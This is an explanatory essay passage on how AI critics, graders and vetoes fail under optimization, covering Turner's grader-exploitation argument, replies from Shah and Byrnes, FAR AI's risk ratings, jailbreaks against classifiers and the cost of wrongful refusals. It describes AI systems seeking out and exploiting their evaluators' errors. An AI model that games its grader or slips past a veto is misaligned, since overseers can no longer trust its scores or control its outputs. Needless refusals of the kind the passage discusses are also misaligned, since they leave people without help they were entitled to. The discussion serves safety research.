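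Even a critic with serious blind spots might be safe to use if nothing searches for those blind spots. In 2022, AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that one popular kind of design guarantees such a search.

Turner's example is an AI that developers want to make diamonds. They build an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. Suppose training works exactly as intended and the actor's only goal is to find the plan with the highest grade. A plan that would make a million diamonds then ranks below a plan that would make none but leads the grader to predict a trillion. With enough possible plans, some will cause such errors, and finding them serves the actor's goal. He was about 95% confident that developers would fail to train a grader that was secure against an actor of similar intelligence.

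He contrasts this with an agent that values diamonds directly. A mother could raise a child who cares about doing what she would judge to be hard work, or a child who cares about working hard. Only the first child gains by fooling her. The second may still misjudge some plans, but will try to avoid those mistakes rather than seek them out.

Turner objects to finished agents whose goal is to get high scores from a grader. Developers can score a model's behaviour during training and use the scores to adjust it without giving it that goal. A person who thinks of three plans and picks the one that sounds best isn't maximizing an evaluation in Turner's sense. His argument therefore doesn't rule out reinforcement learning from a preference model, best-of-n with a few candidates, or a veto.

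However, a search for outputs that the preference model scores highly can find the model's errors even if the generator has no motive to exploit them. Both best-of-n and reinforcement learning found such errors in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and best-of-n can't have given the generator a new motive because it left the generator unchanged.

### Replies from Shah and Byrnes

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, accepted that agents may trick their evaluators but denied that this is a reason to prefer agents that act on learned values instead. Any highly capable system has to select its plans strongly for something. A system that selects for an evaluator's rating may fool the evaluator, while one that selects for values it has learned may have learned the wrong ones. Developers who want diamonds might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones, reward the plan that produced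 them, and so teach the system to value pictures. Or they might teach it to value clear, pretty rocks, and it might later fill the universe with quartz.

Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. People's love for their families varies in its details without leading to disaster, and an agent that cares about diamonds has its own reasons to avoid being fooled about them. Shah agreed about small flaws but not about values aimed at the wrong thing, because the agent would pursue those just as capably.

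They also disagreed about agents that consider only a few plans. Turner thought realistic agents would avoid the parts of the plan space where misleading plans are likely. Shah answered that considering three plans instead of a trillion isn't safe in itself, because it matters how the system came up with those three. Likewise, a veto's error bound is useful only if the generator's original outputs are tolerable.

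Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thought Turner was really objecting to simple, unchanging graders that face an enormous range of plans. A grader could instead compare a plan with a billion familiar patterns, consider whether the plan seems underhanded, and keep learning. Losing a few patterns would then do little harm.

Byrnes also argued that the conflict remains when an agent has its own values. If a developer wants diamonds, either a grader's concept of a diamond or the agent's own may differ from what the developer meant. When the agent's concept differs, no part of the system works against another, but the developer still sees an agent exploiting an edge case. After they talked, Turner attributed much of the disagreement to unclear writing and specified that he meant agents that mainly or only optimize the grader's output.

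The exchange doesn't settle which design is safer, since neither side had experiments comparing them. A veto avoids Turner's problem as long as the generator isn't trying to get past the veto, but Shah's question about what the generator was selected for remains open.

### The face analogy

A related dispute is whether a model can learn human values well enough for developers to rely on it. In 2022 Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, compared values with faces. Nobody can write down exactly what makes an image look like a human face, but image generators learn it from examples, and the faces they produce aren't missing anything vital, so perhaps a model could learn human values equally well.

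Nate Soares of MIRI objected that the proper comparison is with the most face-like image possible, which he expected to look nothing like a person. Defenders of the analogy replied that image generators sample from a learned distribution of faces rather than maximizing a score. One defender set all of a generator's random inputs to zero, the most probable value, and got an ordinary face.

Both sides can be right because they describe different operations. A classifier learns to separate faces from other images in its training data. A search for the highest score can reach images that are very different from both groups and on which nobody tested the classifier. Early image-synthesis programs that maximized a classifier's score produced strange, dreamlike pictures.

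A veto uses a classifier to reject some of a generator's samples, but doesn't maximize the classifier's score. The highest-scoring possible image might be grotesque, but the generator would almost never produce it.

Some intermediate methods use a classifier to steer a generator while keeping its images close to typical ones. These work well for faces because people want typical faces. An opponent of the analogy argued that they would work less well for planning, where the best plans may be unlike anything in the training data. He predicted that a generator trained only on images without faces would make nightmarish faces however well a classifier guided it. A defender replied that developers can retrain the generator and the classifier together as a system meets new situations, and that people plan for unfamiliar futures without much difficulty.

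The face analogy is good evidence that a model can learn a complicated human concept without anyone defining it, which makes it more plausible that a veto could recognize ordinary good and bad conduct. It doesn't show that a learned score for human values would stay accurate under an intensive search for its maximum, or that a system with an accurate model of human values would act on it. Sampling is also less reassuring for conduct than for faces, because typical human behaviour includes a good deal of harm.

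### When a system is likely to exploit its critic

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) offers a more practical way to judge how much a critic's errors matter. The paper comes from FAR AI, the group behind the lie-detector experiment described earlier, and considers a main system and a helper model that developers use to train or check it. The main system is more likely to exploit the helper if it has an incentive to fool the helper, enough ability and computing power to find an exploit, and knowledge of how the helper works. That knowledge can range from a general idea of what tests exist, to query access, to the helper's full code and parameters. The table gives FAR AI's subjective ratings.

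| Use of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model that supplies the reward | Medium | High | High |
| AI assistance for human overseers who give feedback | Medium | High | High |
| Model of human behaviour to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Tool for auditing a trained system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

An auditing tool is exposed to less optimization pressure because it doesn't supply a training signal, so the main system can't learn by trial and error how to fool it. Developers still introduce some pressure when they use its results to stop a training run or change the settings. A system that understands its situation and has long-term goals might also try to fool a single final check, though without practice and perhaps without knowing what the check was.

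A veto on a deployed generator resembles the auditing tool if nobody trains the generator on the veto's decisions. But even without that training, users of a public service who want forbidden answers have an incentive to get past the veto, and they can try thousands of prompts to see which ones work.

FAR AI expected helpers to be exploitable by default. Its researchers had trained an attacking program that beat a superhuman version of KataGo, a Go program, in 97% of games. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers gave a 20% chance that developers would fix such weaknesses before AI transformed the world, and a 35% chance that nobody ever would.

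Later evidence mostly supports the analysis. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that critics stay reliable under heavy optimization only where formal rules decide correctness, as in proof checking, running programs and games, and that human raters, preference models and language-model judges all fail under enough pressure. The amount of pressure matters, since Anthropic's classifiers have made universal jailbreaks much harder to find without eliminating them. Wong and colleagues' judges lost accuracy during training, which also fits FAR AI's ratings, though monitors with random errors held up better than most realistic ones.

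Resistance to attack can also be misleading, because a critic that rejects nearly everything is very hard to fool. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write programs to check the work of AI agents. On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs accepted none of the deliberate attempts to fool them, but they accepted only 23% of valid solutions.

### What a wrong rejection costs

The claim that wrong rejections do little harm depends on what happens after the rejection. In some cases, doing nothing for a while is safe. In Redwood's story-writing task, the system could draw another sentence, and almost any harmless one would do. A programmer whose code fails an automatic check can fix it before anyone runs it.

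In other cases, blocking can do harm. A person who asks what to do about a suspected overdose may be harmed if a guard misclassifies the question as a request to misuse drugs. Holding a security patch for review gives attackers more time to use the flaw it fixes. If a wrong refusal is three times as bad as a wrong answer, then under the rule given earlier, the system should block an answer only when the answer has at least a 75% chance of being bad.

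Stopping partway through a task can also be harmful. Suppose an agent shuts down an old server, and a veto then blocks it from starting the replacement. The service is now offline, which is worse than if the veto had blocked both steps or neither. Developers who want rejection to be the safe option have to make sure the system can stop safely at every point where the veto might act.

Critics don't reliably err toward rejection. The verifiers in Jin and colleagues' study mostly accepted too much. In *VerifierBench*, every model wrote programs that rejected too much. These programs accepted between 21% and 70% of valid solutions and rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid ones.

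Redoing rejected work uses more computing power and can also introduce errors. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that when models checked their own answers once and revised the ones they rejected, they made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and the critic rejects 30% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. It sends back 24 right answers and 12 wrong ones. If revision changes 30% of those right answers to wrong and 30% of those wrong answers to right, the system breaks about seven answers and fixes about four.

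It is also doubtful that wrong rejections are easier to notice. Users see that the system has refused, but often can't tell whether it had a good reason. Developers see a blocked output but not what would have happened if it had passed. A guard that blocks every answer on some subject produces no evidence that those answers were harmless, while a wrong action has consequences that someone might observe. To measure wrong rejections, developers have to review a sample of blocked outputs or score live traffic without blocking it, as Anthropic did in its shadow deployment.

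Wrong rejections are often easier to reverse than wrong approvals. Developers can keep a blocked answer and release it later, but they can't recall a payment or a leaked password. This advantage disappears when the delay itself causes harm.

A veto also can't supply a good option that the generator never proposes. If a medical system suggests four treatments and all of them are wrong, a perfect veto leaves the patient with none. Sampling again helps only if the generator sometimes produces the right treatment. Reinforcement learning can sometimes train a model to give an answer that the original generator would almost never have given. A veto that accepts a fraction a of outputs can make any output at most 1/a times as likely, which limits rare successes as well as rare errors.

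Developers can get around this by telling the generator why the critic rejected its answer and letting it revise. The generator may find something better, but it is also searching for whatever the critic will accept, and it may settle on the nearest unblocked strategy. Jin and colleagues tested such a loop over five rounds. It corrected fewer than 6% of the initially wrong answers, while 67% to 96%, depending on the dataset, were still wrong at the end and had the critic's approval.
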